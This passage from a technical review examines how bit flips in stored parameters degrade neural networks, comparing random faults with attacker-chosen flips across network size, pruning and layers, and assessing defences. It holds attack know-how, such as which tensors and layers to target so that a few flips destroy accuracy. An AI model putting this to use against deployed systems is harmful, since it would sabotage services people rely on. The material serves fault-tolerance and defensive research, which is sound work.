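Random flips usually miss the high-precision tensors. In five of the six convolutional networks, up to 64 flips spread over all parameter bits left the median accuracy almost unchanged. DS-CNN, which has 22,600 parameters, fell to chance accuracy in 33.4% of runs. It keeps 9.7% of its parameter bits in 32-bit tensors, so roughly one random flip in ten hits them. The network with the smallest share keeps about 0.2% of its bits there, so about one flip in 500 hits them.

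The bias's share of a neuron's parameter bits depends on how many inputs the neuron sums. With n inputs, a 32-bit bias makes up 32/(8n + 32) of those bits if the weights are 8-bit and 32/(4n + 32) if they are 4-bit.

| Fan-in | Example | Bias share, 8-bit weights | Bias share, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | One 3 by 3 kernel on one channel | 31% | 47% |
| 64 | 1 by 1 kernel across 64 channels | 5.9% | 11% |
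| 576 | 3 by 3 kernel across 64 channels | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 4,608 | 3 by 3 kernel across 512 channels | 0.09% | 0.17% |

DS-CNN consists mostly of the layer types in the first two rows. Designers of embedded networks favour these layers because they need few weights, but having few weights also makes the biases a larger target. The biases would be a smaller target in a small network whose neurons have a high fan-in.

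### Narrower weights and changing weights

Storing the weights in fewer bits does not reduce the exposure, because the biases and normalisation weights keep their width. When Abumandour and colleagues confined bit flips to the high-precision tensors, ResNet-8 fell to chance accuracy in 98.1% of runs with 6-bit weights and 98.7% with 4-bit weights. For ResNet-18, the rates were 97.1% and 94.6%. Llama-3.2-3B failed in 96% of runs in both a 6-bit and a 4-bit format. The 6-bit and 4-bit ResNet-18 models had clean accuracies of about 82%, compared with 95.9% for the 8-bit model, so small differences between the rates are weak evidence about the effect of precision. Narrower weights should make random flips more dangerous, because by the fan-in calculation they nearly double the biases' share of the bits in most layers.

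The weakness also persists when the weights' values change. Abumandour and colleagues continued training the six convolutional networks for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, while flipping up to four bits before each epoch. Training changed up to 40.1% of the 8-bit weights, yet four of the networks reached chance accuracy in every run. The other two, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, recovered some accuracy between flips and reached chance accuracy in 92% and 44% of runs, respectively. The random differences in training that can change a flip count fourfold therefore seem to matter less here than how the network stores its parameters.

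### Why limiting activations did not help

Ranger, an earlier defence, records the largest activation each layer produces on a sample of training images and clips anything above it. Abumandour and colleagues added it to all six convolutional networks, but their attack's success rate did not change. An 8-bit network already clips its activations, and in 91% of the activation layers Ranger's limits matched the ends of the 8-bit range. A large bias error pushes a channel to one of these ends for every input. The layer can also produce that value in normal operation, so clipping leaves it unchanged, but the channel no longer carries any information about the image.

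Applying separate limits for each channel after every operation substantially reduced the attack's success rate only on ResNet-50, where it fell from 89.8% to 66.5%. On the other five networks, the rate stayed between 96.8% and 100%.

The researchers also tested DeepDyve, which runs a smaller checker network and repeats the main calculation when the two disagree. After 20 flips in each network, DeepDyve raised an alarm on over 96% of inputs. Repeating the calculation did not restore the correct answers because it used the same corrupted parameters.

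### Protecting only a few parameters

Most existing defences protect the weights but not the high-precision tensors, according to Abumandour and colleagues. Some are built on the assumption that biases are too small a target to hit, and others protect only the top bits of 8-bit weights. Binarising the weights of ResNet-20 raises the average number of bit flips the standard search needs from 28 to 541, but the biases stay in a wide format because reducing them to one bit would lower accuracy too much. *Rotated Robustness* (2026), a defence for language models, rotates a layer's inputs and adjusts its weights to match. It does not cover normalisation weights, because scaling each channel and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first.

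Protecting these parameters should take little extra memory. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues suggest storing and checking redundant copies of the biases alone, though they did not test this. DS-CNN's parameter count and 9.7% share imply about 590 biases, so a second copy would take about 2.4 KB. For the four language models, copying the high-precision tensors would add less than 0.04% to parameter storage. Comparing two copies can reveal a fault but not which copy is correct, so repair would need a third copy or an intact original to reload.

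Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues make another untested suggestion, which needs no extra memory. In many biases, the top 15 or 16 bits repeat the sign, so a bit that differs from its neighbours would indicate a flip. This check would miss flips in lower bits that can still do damage and raise false alarms for the few biases that need 30 bits or more.

Designers could also store biases in fewer bits. In principle, a bit flip could then move a bias by no more than about the size of the largest bias in its layer, instead of by as much as 2³¹ units. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance*, compared 8-bit with 32-bit biases in a U-Net and found that the overall segmentation score changed by less than 0.08, but they did not inject faults into the 8-bit version.

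None of these measures would protect the weights. An attacker who could no longer use the biases would have to search again for which weight bits to flip, and 6 to 19 flips were enough on four of the six convolutional networks.

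## Are networks with more parameters harder to damage?

A larger network usually keeps more of its accuracy than a small one after the same number of random bit flips, mainly because the flips affect a smaller fraction of its parameters. There is little evidence that size still helps when the number of flips grows in proportion to the network. Extra parameters offer no reliable protection when an attacker chooses which bits to flip.

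People who call large networks more robust can mean that a smaller share of their parameters is critical, that they survive the same flip count better, or that they survive the same bit error rate better. A simple calculation connects these claims. Suppose a network stores B parameter bits, and a fraction s of them would each do serious harm if flipped. The average number of harmful flips is then

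k · s for k random flips, and p · B · s at a bit error rate of p

At a fixed number of bit flips, a larger network suffers fewer harmful flips only if s, the fraction of bits that do harm when flipped alone, falls as the network grows. At a fixed bit error rate, s has to fall faster than the total number of bits, B, rises. This calculation leaves out the damage that builds up from many flips that would be harmless alone, so it can't replace experiments.

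### The share of critical parameters

In 2019, Hong and colleagues compared two digit classifiers that differed only in width. The wide version had twice as many kernels or neurons in every layer, which gave it about four times as many parameters (85,670 instead of 21,840). Vulnerable parameters also rose about fourfold, from 10,972 to 42,812, so their share hardly changed, at 50.2% in the narrow network and 50.0% in the wide one. Two CIFAR-10 networks that differed in the same way had shares of 46.7% and 46.8%. In both pairs, the wide network was slightly more accurate when undamaged but no more robust on this measure.

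The share of vulnerable parameters also stays similar over a much larger range of sizes. VGG16 has over 6,000 times as many parameters as the small digit classifier, and 42% of the VGG16 parameters that Hong and colleagues sampled were vulnerable. InceptionV3 had a lower share, 40.8%, mostly because it stores parameters that it doesn't use after training. When Hong and colleagues left these out, the share rose to 46.5%, which implies that they made up about 12% of the total.

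If the share of vulnerable parameters is constant, extra width does not lower the chance that a single random flip is harmful, and it makes a fixed bit error rate more dangerous. At one flip per million bits, the small digit classifier would have 0.7 flips on average and VGG16 about 4,400. If each vulnerable parameter has one harmful bit, the digit classifier would have an average of about 0.01 harmful flips and VGG16 about 58.

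These figures apply to 32-bit floating-point networks. In a quantised network, the share of critical bits can fall as layers get wider, because the 32-bit biases take up a smaller part of the memory. In a fully connected layer with 64 inputs and 64 neurons, doubling both numbers quadruples the weights but only doubles the biases. With 8-bit weights, this reduces the biases' share of the layer's bits from 5.9% to 3.0%. A given number of random flips would then hit the biases about half as often. At a fixed bit error rate, however, the biases would receive twice as many flips, because there are twice as many of them. Adding more layers of the same width would leave the biases' share unchanged.

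### Language models from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, flipped between 50 and 10,000 bits in language models of different sizes. They found that small models lost much more accuracy than large ones after the same number of flips. They attribute this to redundancy, meaning that a large model has spare parameters and spreads what it has learned across many of them.

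The table lists the accuracies that Yan and colleagues discuss, with the number of flips divided by the size of the model.

| Parameters | Flips | Flips per billion parameters | Accuracy after the flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 5,000 | 3,333 | 0.048 |
| 7 billion | 5,000 | 714 | 0.153 |
| 7 billion | 500 | 71 | 0.407 |
| 70 billion | 5,000 | 71 | 0.584 |

After 5,000 bit flips, the largest model still gave correct answers more than half the time, while the smallest had almost stopped working. But the smallest model had 47 times as many flips per parameter, with one for every 300,000 parameters compared with one for every 14 million in the largest. The result supports the claim that large models survive the same number of flips better, but it does not test whether they survive the same bit error rate better.

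A fairer test of that claim compares 500 flips in the 7-billion-parameter model with 5,000 flips in the 70-billion-parameter model, since both received about 71 flips per billion parameters. The difference in accuracy is then much smaller, with the 7-billion model at 0.407 and the 70-billion model at 0.584. Some or all of this difference could have existed before the attack, because larger language models usually score higher. If the undamaged 7-billion model's accuracy was 70% of the 70-billion model's, for example about 0.52 against 0.75, both lost the same fraction of their accuracy.

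Yan and colleagues do not report each model's clean accuracy or number format for this comparison. The format matters because equal flips per parameter mean equal bit error rates only if both models use the same number of bits per parameter. In another experiment, they used a 1.5-billion-parameter model with mostly 4-bit weights, while their mathematical description assumes 16 bits per parameter. If one of the two larger models used 4 bits per parameter and the other used 16, their bit error rates would differ fourfold.

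They also don't say whether the flips in the size comparison were random or chosen. The 7-billion-parameter model still had an accuracy of 0.407 after 500 flips, which suggests that most of the flips were not well chosen. Abumandour and colleagues reduced language models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters to chance accuracy with a few dozen flips by confining the flips to high-precision tensors.

In the table, accuracy falls as the number of flips per parameter rises. That number and differences in clean accuracy might therefore explain the whole pattern, even if size adds no protection. To separate these effects, researchers would need to attack several sizes of one model family in the same format and at the same bit error rates, and report how much of its clean accuracy each model keeps.

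Being larger gives floating-point image classifiers a smaller advantage. In 2024 tests by Levy and colleagues, a large VGG network lost less accuracy than a network with about 50,000 weights after the same number of bit flips, but the gap narrowed as the flips increased. Results varied widely between runs, and the VGG network would have received many more flips at the same bit error rate.

### Depth under chosen flips

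Adding layers gives a network more parameters without making any layer wider. In their 2019 attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, Rakin and colleagues needed more bit flips for ResNet-56 than for ResNet-20 at all three weight precisions. ResNet-56 has about three times as many parameters because it repeats each type of building block three times as often. Its median flip count was 1.8 times as high with 8-bit weights, 1.5 times with 6-bit weights and three times with 4-bit weights. The flip count rose as fast as the network's size only with 4-bit weights. With 6-bit and 8-bit weights, the attacker had to flip a smaller fraction of the bits in the deeper network.

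The increase was also uneven. With 8-bit weights, ResNet-44 needed slightly fewer flips than ResNet-32, and individual attacks on ResNet-44 took between 6 and 22 flips. The five attacks on each network used different images but the same trained weights, so they don't show how much the number of flips would change after retraining. In the later tests by Hector and colleagues, retraining alone changed the average number of flips for an 8-bit ResNet-20 almost fourfold. A 1.8-fold rise is therefore weak evidence that depth protects a network.

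On ImageNet, the trend was slightly reversed. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 each needed two fewer flips than ResNet-18, although they have about twice as many parameters. This difference is too small to establish Rakin and colleagues' conclusion that larger ResNets are easier to attack, especially with only one trained copy of each network. Depth was also not the only difference between the networks, since ResNet-50 uses another type of building block. Unlike the CIFAR-10 networks, the ImageNet networks were not retrained after quantisation.

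The two sets of results suggest that depth has at most a modest effect on the number of chosen bit flips an attacker needs. Theory does not predict a consistent benefit from depth either, because extra layers can amplify or suppress an error depending on their weights.

### Small networks on embedded devices

Embedded networks are small enough for a single disturbance to reach a large part of them. Breier and colleagues describe an experiment in which Goswami and colleagues aimed magnetic pulses at a small embedded device while it loaded a network's weights. The pulses reduced the accuracy of lightweight models by up to 40%, while larger models lost less. The networks were versions of MobileNet, ResNet and EfficientNet for CIFAR-10 images, with weights stored as 8-bit integers in FRAM, a memory that retains its contents without power.

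Breier and colleagues suggest that the larger models had more redundancy. Another possible explanation is that a pulse may corrupt about the same number of bytes whichever network the device is loading, and so damage a smaller share of a large one. This explanation could also apply to comparisons between networks in Breier and colleagues' own experiment.

The architectures Goswami and colleagues tested also differ in more than size. MobileNet, for example, has many layers in which each neuron sums only nine inputs, so biases occupy an unusually large share of its memory. The experiment is useful evidence that small networks on real hardware are at risk, but it doesn't show that their parameter count is the cause.

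Simulations can change a network's size while keeping the rest of it the same. In *Exploring fault injection attacks against embedded neural networks*, Ren (2024) studied multilayer perceptrons, which consist only of fully connected layers. One network, with 170 weights, classified spine measurements, and another, with 410, classified breast tumours. Both had two hidden layers of ten neurons, and the second was larger only because its data had 30 input values instead of six.

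Ren stored each weight in a 12-bit format with a limited range, flipped every bit in turn and ranked the bits by the accuracy lost. Flipping the three most damaging bits together reduced the spine network's accuracy by 40%. In the larger tumour network, flipping the 20 most damaging bits reduced accuracy by only about 5%, and accuracy was still 70 to 75% after 100 flips. The tumour network also did better relative to its size, since 20 flips were 0.4% of its weight bits and three flips were 0.15% of the spine network's. But the two networks performed different tasks, and a network whose classes are easy to tell apart can tolerate larger errors before its answers change.

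Ren's tests with faults that force a bit to 0 also don't isolate the effect of parameter count. The worst such fault left an iris classifier with 70 weights at 65% accuracy and a wine classifier with 490 weights at 93%, but the wine classifier also had an extra hidden layer and a different task.

Ren then ran a better test, adding neurons to the first hidden layer of the spine and tumour networks without changing their tasks. As the layer grew, accuracy after the most damaging single flip tested gradually rose. This held for flips in both the first and second hidden layers, with results averaged over ten random seeds. Extra width can therefore reduce the damage from even the worst single flip when a network is very small and its number format limits the size of each error. One neuron in a layer of ten may carry much of the signal, and adding neurons can reduce the network's dependence on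 it.

Ren's result does not conflict with the constant share of vulnerable parameters that Hong and colleagues found. A floating-point flip can make one weight so large that no number of unaffected neurons could offset it, whereas the 12-bit format keeps every weight between −16 and 16. The widening experiment tested only one flip at a time, so it does not show how many attacker-chosen flips the wider networks could withstand.

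### Does pruning make a network more fragile?

Pruning deletes weights that contribute little to a network's output, usually those closest to zero, and then retrains the network to recover any lost accuracy. It lets researchers reduce the parameter count while keeping the layers in the same arrangement.

Suppose a network has one million weights, of which 100,000 are critical, and pruning removes 800,000 of the others. A random flip would have a 10% chance of hitting a critical weight before pruning and a 50% chance afterwards. With 100 flips, average critical hits would rise from 10 to 50. At a rate of one flip per 10,000 weights, the original network would receive 100 flips and the pruned one 20, and both would average 10 critical hits. Pruning can therefore look harmful at a fixed flip count and neutral at a fixed rate. The comparison assumes that the device stops storing the deleted weights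 and that pruning does not make the remaining weights more important.

Guillemé and colleagues simulated random bit flips in an 8-bit image classifier similar to AlexNet, at several levels of pruning. According to Breier and colleagues, the classifier became more sensitive to bit flips as pruning removed more weights, presumably because fewer spare parameters remained. The example above predicts the same result for a fixed number of flips, even if pruning doesn't change the importance of any critical weight.

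Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, found that the number of parameters had no clear effect on how easily a network was damaged. They trained a small digit classifier, with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, to resist malicious changes to its input images. They removed up to 80% of its weights, retrained it and then set a random share of the remaining weights to zero. Before this last step, accuracy was about 98% at every level of pruning. The table shows the results of setting 40% of the remaining weights to zero, averaged over five training runs.

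| Weights pruned | Faulty weights as a share of the original network | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 70.4% | 31.1 points |
| 20% | 32% | 80.9% | 13.8 points |
| 40% | 24% | 93.6% | 1.4 points |
| 60% | 16% | 89.1% | 7.0 points |
| 80% | 8% | 72.4% | 17.0 points |

The most heavily pruned network did about as well as the unpruned one, although moderately pruned networks had higher averages. Results varied too much between runs to show that moderate pruning helped. When Dangarikar and Merkel set 80% of the remaining weights to zero, accuracy fell to between 11% and 13% at every level of pruning.

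This result is compatible with the one from Guillemé and colleagues, because making a fixed share of weights faulty produces fewer faults in a pruned network. At a 40% fault rate, the unpruned network had five times as many faulty weights as the network with 80% pruning, but the two had similar accuracy, so the pruned network was more sensitive per faulty weight. Dangarikar and Merkel simulated faults by setting weights to zero, which is usually much milder than a bit flip that makes a weight large, so their experiment provides little evidence about how pruning affects tolerance to bit flips. They cite a 1991 study by Segee and Carter, which found that pruning had no significant effect on tolerance to zeroing a single weight.

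The experiment also shows that being able to prune a network doesn't prove it tolerates faults. The network kept 98.3% accuracy when Dangarikar and Merkel removed the smallest 80% of its weights and retrained it, but accuracy fell to 11.8% when they set a random 80% to zero without retraining. Pruning selects the least important weights and lets the others adjust, whereas a fault does neither.

### When less memory means fewer faults

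If every memory cell is equally likely to fail, a smaller network suffers fewer faults, but each one may be more harmful. Gracia-Morán, Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Dependability analysis of neural networks implemented in Arduino*, measured this trade-off on a small robot. Its network had five hidden neurons and turned readings from three distance sensors into steering and speed commands. They reduced the network's memory by storing each weight in fewer bits rather than removing weights, but the same reasoning applies to both.

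They flipped every bit of every weight and counted a failure when an output changed by more than 5%. Their percentages imply that a single random flip caused a failure about 0.6% of the time with 32-bit floating-point weights and 1.9% of the time with 8-bit weights. The 8-bit version was therefore over three times as sensitive to each flip. But it used a quarter as many weight bits, so at the same bit error rate it would have about 18% fewer failures.

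Gracia-Morán and colleagues conclude that the smaller versions are more robust in realistic conditions. Their formula multiplies the failure rate of a memory cell by the number of cells and the number of failures. But in a test that flips every bit, the number of failures already grows with the number of cells, so the formula probably overstates the advantage of a smaller memory. A fairer comparison would multiply the expected number of flips by the fraction of flips that cause a failure.

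A smaller memory helps only if the disturbance affects each cell with the same probability. An attacker who can flip a fixed number of bits anywhere in the parameters would cause more failures in the 8-bit version of the robot's network. For the same reason, a pruned network may suit a device exposed to accidental memory errors but not one whose attacker can concentrate a fixed number of flips on its parameters.

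### Why redundancy helps less against chosen flips

Redundancy protects a network from random flips partly by adding bits that can flip without causing serious damage. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip avoids these. In the 8-bit ResNet-18 whose accuracy Rakin and colleagues destroyed with 13 chosen flips, the chance that 100 random flips would hit any of those 13 bits is about 1 in 70,000. Adding another 93 million unimportant bits would halve that chance, but it would not protect the 13 bits from an attacker who knows where they are.

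Random errors also tend to cancel. If 100 flips each shift a sum by one unit in a random direction, the total shift is typically about 10 units. An attacker can select 100 flips that all shift the sum in the same direction, for a total of 100 units. Spreading a computation over more neurons makes each error smaller, but it does not make the attacker's errors cancel.

A larger network also gives the attacker more bits to choose from. Rakin and colleagues tried to make a network more robust by including one chosen bit flip with each batch of training images, but the attack still succeeded. They attribute this to the huge number of possible flips, because a network trained to tolerate several will still have other vulnerable bits. A larger network does not necessarily take many flips to damage either. Yan and colleagues report that flipping one critical bit can disable a language model with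 over a billion parameters.

Copying important parts of a network can be more effective than relying on spare parameters. Guillemé and colleagues proposed selective redundancy, which protects only part of the network and uses hardware voting to correct errors. Breier and colleagues report that, under random flips, this method improved the pruned classifier's fault tolerance by about 96% compared with no protection.

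In a common form of voting, the hardware keeps three copies of a value and uses the one on which at least two agree. If each copy of a bit is wrong with an independent probability q, the vote is wrong with probability

3q² − 2q³

When q is 1 in 100, this is about 1 in 3,400, so voting makes random errors 34 times less likely. An attacker who can choose the bits needs only two flips instead of one, because two identical wrong copies win the vote. Protecting a tenth of the weights this way would add about 20% to weight storage, but the attacker could still target the rest.

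## Which layers are the most sensitive?

In most convolutional networks that researchers have tested, a corrupted weight does the most damage in the first few layers. In a fully connected network, the last layer can be the most sensitive. However, early convolutional layers hold few weights, so most random faults hit other layers, and the ranking of layers can change with how researchers count faults.

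### Why position and layer type matter

An error in an early layer passes through every later layer. Under the recurrence for depth given earlier, the error grows if those layers amplify it and shrinks if they dampen it, so an early position doesn't by itself make a layer sensitive.

In a convolutional layer, a single wrong weight also does damage in many places, because the layer reuses it across the image. If a fault changes a kernel weight by Δw, the kernel's sum at position (i, j) changes by

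Δw · x(i + r, j + s)

where x is the input channel that the weight multiplies, and r and s give the weight's place in the kernel. The error is a shifted copy of the whole input channel, multiplied by Δw. In a fully connected layer, the same fault changes only one neuron's sum.

For example, a common kernel for detecting horizontal edges has the rows (1, 2, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, −2, −1). Where the image has a uniform brightness of 0.5, the products cancel and the result is 0. If a fault turns the −2 into 2, the weights add up to 4 and the result in those areas becomes 2, as if they contained edges. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, produced this effect in a real image classifier by flipping the sign of one large weight in the first layer. They also found that two sign flips in the same kernel can partly cancel. In the example, also flipping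 the sign of the 2 in the top row brings the sum of the weights back to 0.

The last layer is sensitive because no later layer can dampen an error in its output. Each class score is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so changing a weight by Δw changes one class score by Δw · a, where a is the activation it multiplies. If the activations come from ReLU, they are never negative, so a fault that increases a weight never lowers that class's score. If the increase is large enough, the network may choose that class for most images.

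### Chosen flips in convolutional networks

In 2022, Hector and colleagues recorded where the standard search placed its flips in 8-bit CIFAR-10 networks and how much of the lost accuracy each layer's flips caused. ResNet-20 has one convolutional layer, then three stages of six convolutional layers each, then a fully connected layer. The shares of weights and the number of uses in the table below are calculated from the network's standard layer sizes.

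| Part of ResNet-20 | Share of weights | Maximum uses of each weight per image | Share of chosen flips | Share of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.2% | 1,024 | 21.4% | 23.9% |
| Stage 1 | 5.2% | 1,024 | 28.3% | 49.1% |
| Stage 2 | 18.9% | 256 | 24.0% | 20.5% |
| Stage 3 | 75.6% | 64 | 21.6% | 5.6% |
| Fully connected layer | 0.2% | 1 | 4.8% | 1.0% |

The first convolution and stage 1 contain about 5% of the weights but account for 73% of the damage. Stage 3 contains three quarters of the weights but accounts for less than 6% of the damage.

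Faults in the fully connected layer did very little total damage, the least in the table, but the layer has only 640 weights. Per weight, they did over 50 times as much damage as faults in stage 3 and nearly four times as much as those in stage 2, which ranks the layer third.

In VGG-11, the flips and the damage were concentrated even more in the early layers. Flips in the first layer made up 22% of the total and caused 51% of the damage, and those in the second made up 15% and caused 26%. The eighth and last convolutional layer had no flips, although it has about 2.4 million weights compared with 1,728 in the first. The fully connected layers together had 13% of the flips, which caused 2% of the damage.

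These results do not separate the effect of position from that of weight reuse. Both networks shrink the image as it passes through them, so later layers use each weight fewer times. In VGG-11, the number of uses falls from 1,024 in the first layer to four in the last convolutional layer.

Each layer's share of the damage also depends on the order of the flips. A flip made when accuracy is already close to chance cannot lower it much further, so a layer attacked late in the search will appear less sensitive than one attacked early.

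More recent work with another method also points to the early layers. Galil and colleagues flipped the sign bits of the largest weights in floating-point networks, without using gradients. In ShuffleNetV2, a compact ImageNet classifier, one flip within the first two layers caused a relative accuracy drop of 93.9%, while five flips within the last five layers caused a drop of only 1.1%. Early layers were disproportionately sensitive in many of the 48 ImageNet networks they tested.

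The most harmful fault was not always in the first layer. When Galil and colleagues confined the flip in ShuffleNetV2 to the first layer, accuracy dropped by 59.5%, so the more harmful weight must have been in the second layer. They selected weights by size, which can miss smaller weights that matter more. When they selected from all layers, five flips reduced accuracy by only 0.4%. The small drop for the last layers is therefore weaker evidence than the large drop for the first ones.

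### Fully connected networks

The pattern can reverse in networks without convolution. Hector and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with four fully connected layers of 512, 256, 128 and 10 neurons, trained at two learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each training update). At the lower rate, every chosen flip was in the last layer, which holds about 0.2% of the weights. At the higher rate, the second layer received 56% of the flips and accounted for 66% of the damage, compared with 20% and 13% for the third layer and 24% and 21% for the last.

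The first layer had no flips at either rate, although it holds about 71% of the weights. Changing only the training settings changed which layer was attacked most, so the architecture alone does not determine this.

Hector and colleagues then added a convolutional layer with 32 kernels in front of the same network. The standard search still put nearly all its flips in the last layer, but an attack confined to the new first layer needed far fewer flips. In the original network, confining the attack to the first layer made it weaker. Both first layers receive the image directly, so being first can't explain the difference. Weight reuse is a more likely cause, since each of the 288 convolutional weights acts across the whole image, while a weight in the fully connected first layer acts once.

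The search missed the more damaging layer because of how gradients depend on later weights. For the weight w_ij from neuron i to neuron j, the gradient of the loss L is

∂L/∂w_ij = a_i · ρ_j, where ρ_j = σ′(o_j) · Σ_k w_jk · ρ_k

Here a_i is the activation of neuron i, o_j is the sum computed by neuron j, σ′ is the slope of the activation function, and k runs over the neurons in the next layer. The gradient of an early weight includes later weights as factors, so flipping a later weight can change that gradient. After ten flips in the last layer, the gradients in the convolutional layer had risen considerably. The search selects each flip by its immediate effect, so it did not test whether a series of flips in the first layer would do better.

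The layer with the most bit flips in a particular search may therefore not be the most sensitive one. In convolutional networks such as ResNet-20 and VGG-11, the largest gradients are in the early layers, so the standard search is less likely to miss the most sensitive layer.

### Residual connections

In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) used Rowhammer to flip chosen bits in 8-bit networks. Most of the flips were in the earlier layers in networks without residual connections, such as VGG and AlexNet. In ResNets, they were concentrated near the first and last layers.

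The detailed results from Hector and colleagues fit this pattern. In ResNet-20, the last pair of convolutional layers received 14.8% of the flips, while each of the two pairs before it received about 3%, but the flips in the last pair caused only 4.6% of the damage.

Yao and colleagues give the usual explanation for why layers at both ends of a network generally matter, which is that early errors grow as they spread and late errors directly affect the output. This also applies to networks without residual connections, so it does not explain why ResNets differ. Shortcuts may cause the difference by letting errors bypass layers that would otherwise change them, but this remains untested.

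The evidence for the difference is also thin. VGG-11 needed only three bit flips, and the main text of *DeepHammer* places all of them in the last three layers, which contradicts the pattern described in its appendix. For VGG-16, Yao and colleagues list three alternative sets of flips. In the smallest set, nine of the 13 flips fall within about the first 82,000 weights, but every set also includes a flip in the same late part of memory.

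Their search allowed only one flip in each 4 KB page of memory, which holds 4,096 weights. ResNet-20's first convolution has 432 weights, so it would normally fit into one page and could take only one of the 21 flips. Hector and colleagues set no such limit and found about a fifth of the flips in that layer. A limit per page shifts flips towards larger layers, even if those layers are less sensitive.

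It is still unclear whether residual connections also make a network harder to damage overall. Yao and colleagues suspected that they do. Their ResNets needed 21 to 24 flips, compared with three for VGG-11 and five for AlexNet. But two flips ruined MobileNet-V2, which also has residual connections, and in later tests by Hector and colleagues, ResNet-20 needed fewer flips than VGG-11 on average. None of these studies compared the same network with and without its residual connections.

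### Faults in blocks of memory

A magnetic pulse disturbs a region of memory, which may contain part of a layer or many layers. In their 2026 experiment, Breier and colleagues corrupted one segment of up to 4 MB at a time. With INT8 weights, a full segment holds about 4.2 million weights, and the last segment holds the rest. The table gives the accuracy after each fault and the size of the last segment, which is calculated from the standard size of each network.

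| INT8 network | Segments | Weights in last segment | Accuracy, first segment | Accuracy, middle segment | Accuracy, last segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3 | 3.3 million | 0.1% | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 6 | 0.8 million | 0.1% | 0.1% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 7 | 0.4 million | 0.2% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
| VGG-11 | 32 | 2.8 million | 0.2% | 68.1% | 54.1% |

A fault in the first segment always reduced accuracy to about chance, and Breier and colleagues conclude that the ResNets are most sensitive in their early layers. The result is consistent with that conclusion but does not isolate the early layers, because the first segment of ResNet-18 covers 14 of its 18 main layers if the weights are stored in layer order.

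The higher accuracy after faults in the last segment may be due more to the segment's size than to its position. In ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, the last segment has at most a fifth as many weights as a full segment. In ResNet-18, where the last segment is nearly full, faults in it reduced accuracy to 6.4%.

VGG-11 allows a fairer comparison because its first and middle segments are the same size. The same pulse destroyed the network when it hit the first segment and did no visible harm when it hit the middle one. However, the first segment contains nearly half of all the convolutional weights, while the middle one contains about 4% of a fully connected layer with 103 million weights. The result therefore shows that this layer can tolerate damage to a small part of it, but not how a convolutional layer in the middle of the network would respond.

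Faults in the last segment of VGG-11, which holds about 70% of the final layer's weights, only reduced accuracy from 68% to 54%. A network can therefore keep most of its accuracy after extensive corruption of its final layer if many of the faulty weights end up close to zero, as they did here.

Each segment also had many more faults in its first 2 MB than in the rest. The earliest layers sit at the start of the first segment, where the faults were densest. To compare layers fairly, an experiment would have to put each layer in the same part of the chip and corrupt the same number of weights in each.

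### Random faults, layer by layer

Researchers can test layers separately by injecting a random sample of faults into each one, a method called statistical fault injection. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, calculate the size of the sample as

n = N / (1 + e² · (N − 1) / (t² · p · (1 − p)))

N is the number of possible faults in the layer, e is the margin of error, t is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and p is the expected share of harmful faults, set to 0.5 because it is unknown. With a margin of one percentage point, n, the number of faults to inject, never exceeds about 9,604, however large the layer. In the study's digit classifier, a layer of 2,400 weights needs 9,039 faults, and a layer of 3.2 million needs 9,604.

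In experiments first published in 2019, each fault held one bit of a 32-bit floating-point weight at 0 or 1. In a digit classifier, a fault counted as harmful if it changed the predicted digit or shifted the confidence of the top class by more than 5%. The share of harmful faults was about 50% higher in the classifier's two convolutional layers than in its two fully connected ones. In Tiny YOLO, a network that locates objects in images, only the first layer stood out as more sensitive.

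The margin of error covers the choice of faults but not the choice of images. Ruospo and colleagues used 37 images of digits, and seven photographs for Tiny YOLO. One photograph, a crowded picture of horses, raised the share of harmful faults in the first layer by 10%, so the difference between layers could be larger or smaller with other images.

A layer can be more sensitive to each fault and still contribute little to the overall risk. If a fault lands on every weight with equal probability, the share of all faults that do harm through layer l is

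(N_l / N_total) · s_l

where N_l is the number of weights in the layer, N_total is the number in the network, and s_l is the share of the layer's faults that are harmful. The convolutional layers of the digit classifier hold only 1.6% of its weights. Even if their faults are one and a half times as likely to do harm, they account for about 2.4% of all harmful random faults. The fully connected layers account for the rest.

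Other tests with random faults also found the early layers more sensitive. *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow* (2020) reports that random flips in two VGG networks tended to do less harm in each successive block of convolutional layers. A simpler convolutional network behaved differently, which suggests that the number and size of the kernels matter as well as position. In the quantised U-Net discussed earlier, random flips in the 8-bit weights hardly affected the results unless they were in the first layer.

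*SANAI* measures sensitivity by flipping bits in one layer at a time, at the same low rate, and recording the loss of accuracy. The most fragile layers were a few early or narrow ones with few weights, while the large late layers were robust. Large layers receive more flips at a fixed rate, which should make them look more sensitive, so this result is stronger evidence of a difference in sensitivity per weight than it would be if every layer had received the same number of flips.

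The ranking can change when the fault hits a calculation instead of a stored weight. Ruospo and colleagues note that their result for the digit classifier is the opposite of an earlier finding for transient errors. Weight reuse may explain part of the difference, because a corrupted kernel weight affects the whole channel, while a transient error in one activation affects a single position.

Testing every layer takes time, but it is getting faster. *TreeFI* (2026) uses the values of the weights to choose which faults to test. On ResNet8, a small image classifier, it needed 79,426 injections and one and a half hours, while ordinary statistical fault injection needed 753,050 injections and over 14 hours. The two methods gave similar estimates of each layer's failure rate.

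### Protecting only some layers

Because the damage is unevenly distributed, a defender might protect only the most sensitive layers. In ResNet-20, the chosen bit flips in the first convolution and stage 1 caused 73% of the damage that Hector and colleagues measured. Those layers hold about 14,000 weights, so two extra 8-bit copies of them would take about 28 KB.

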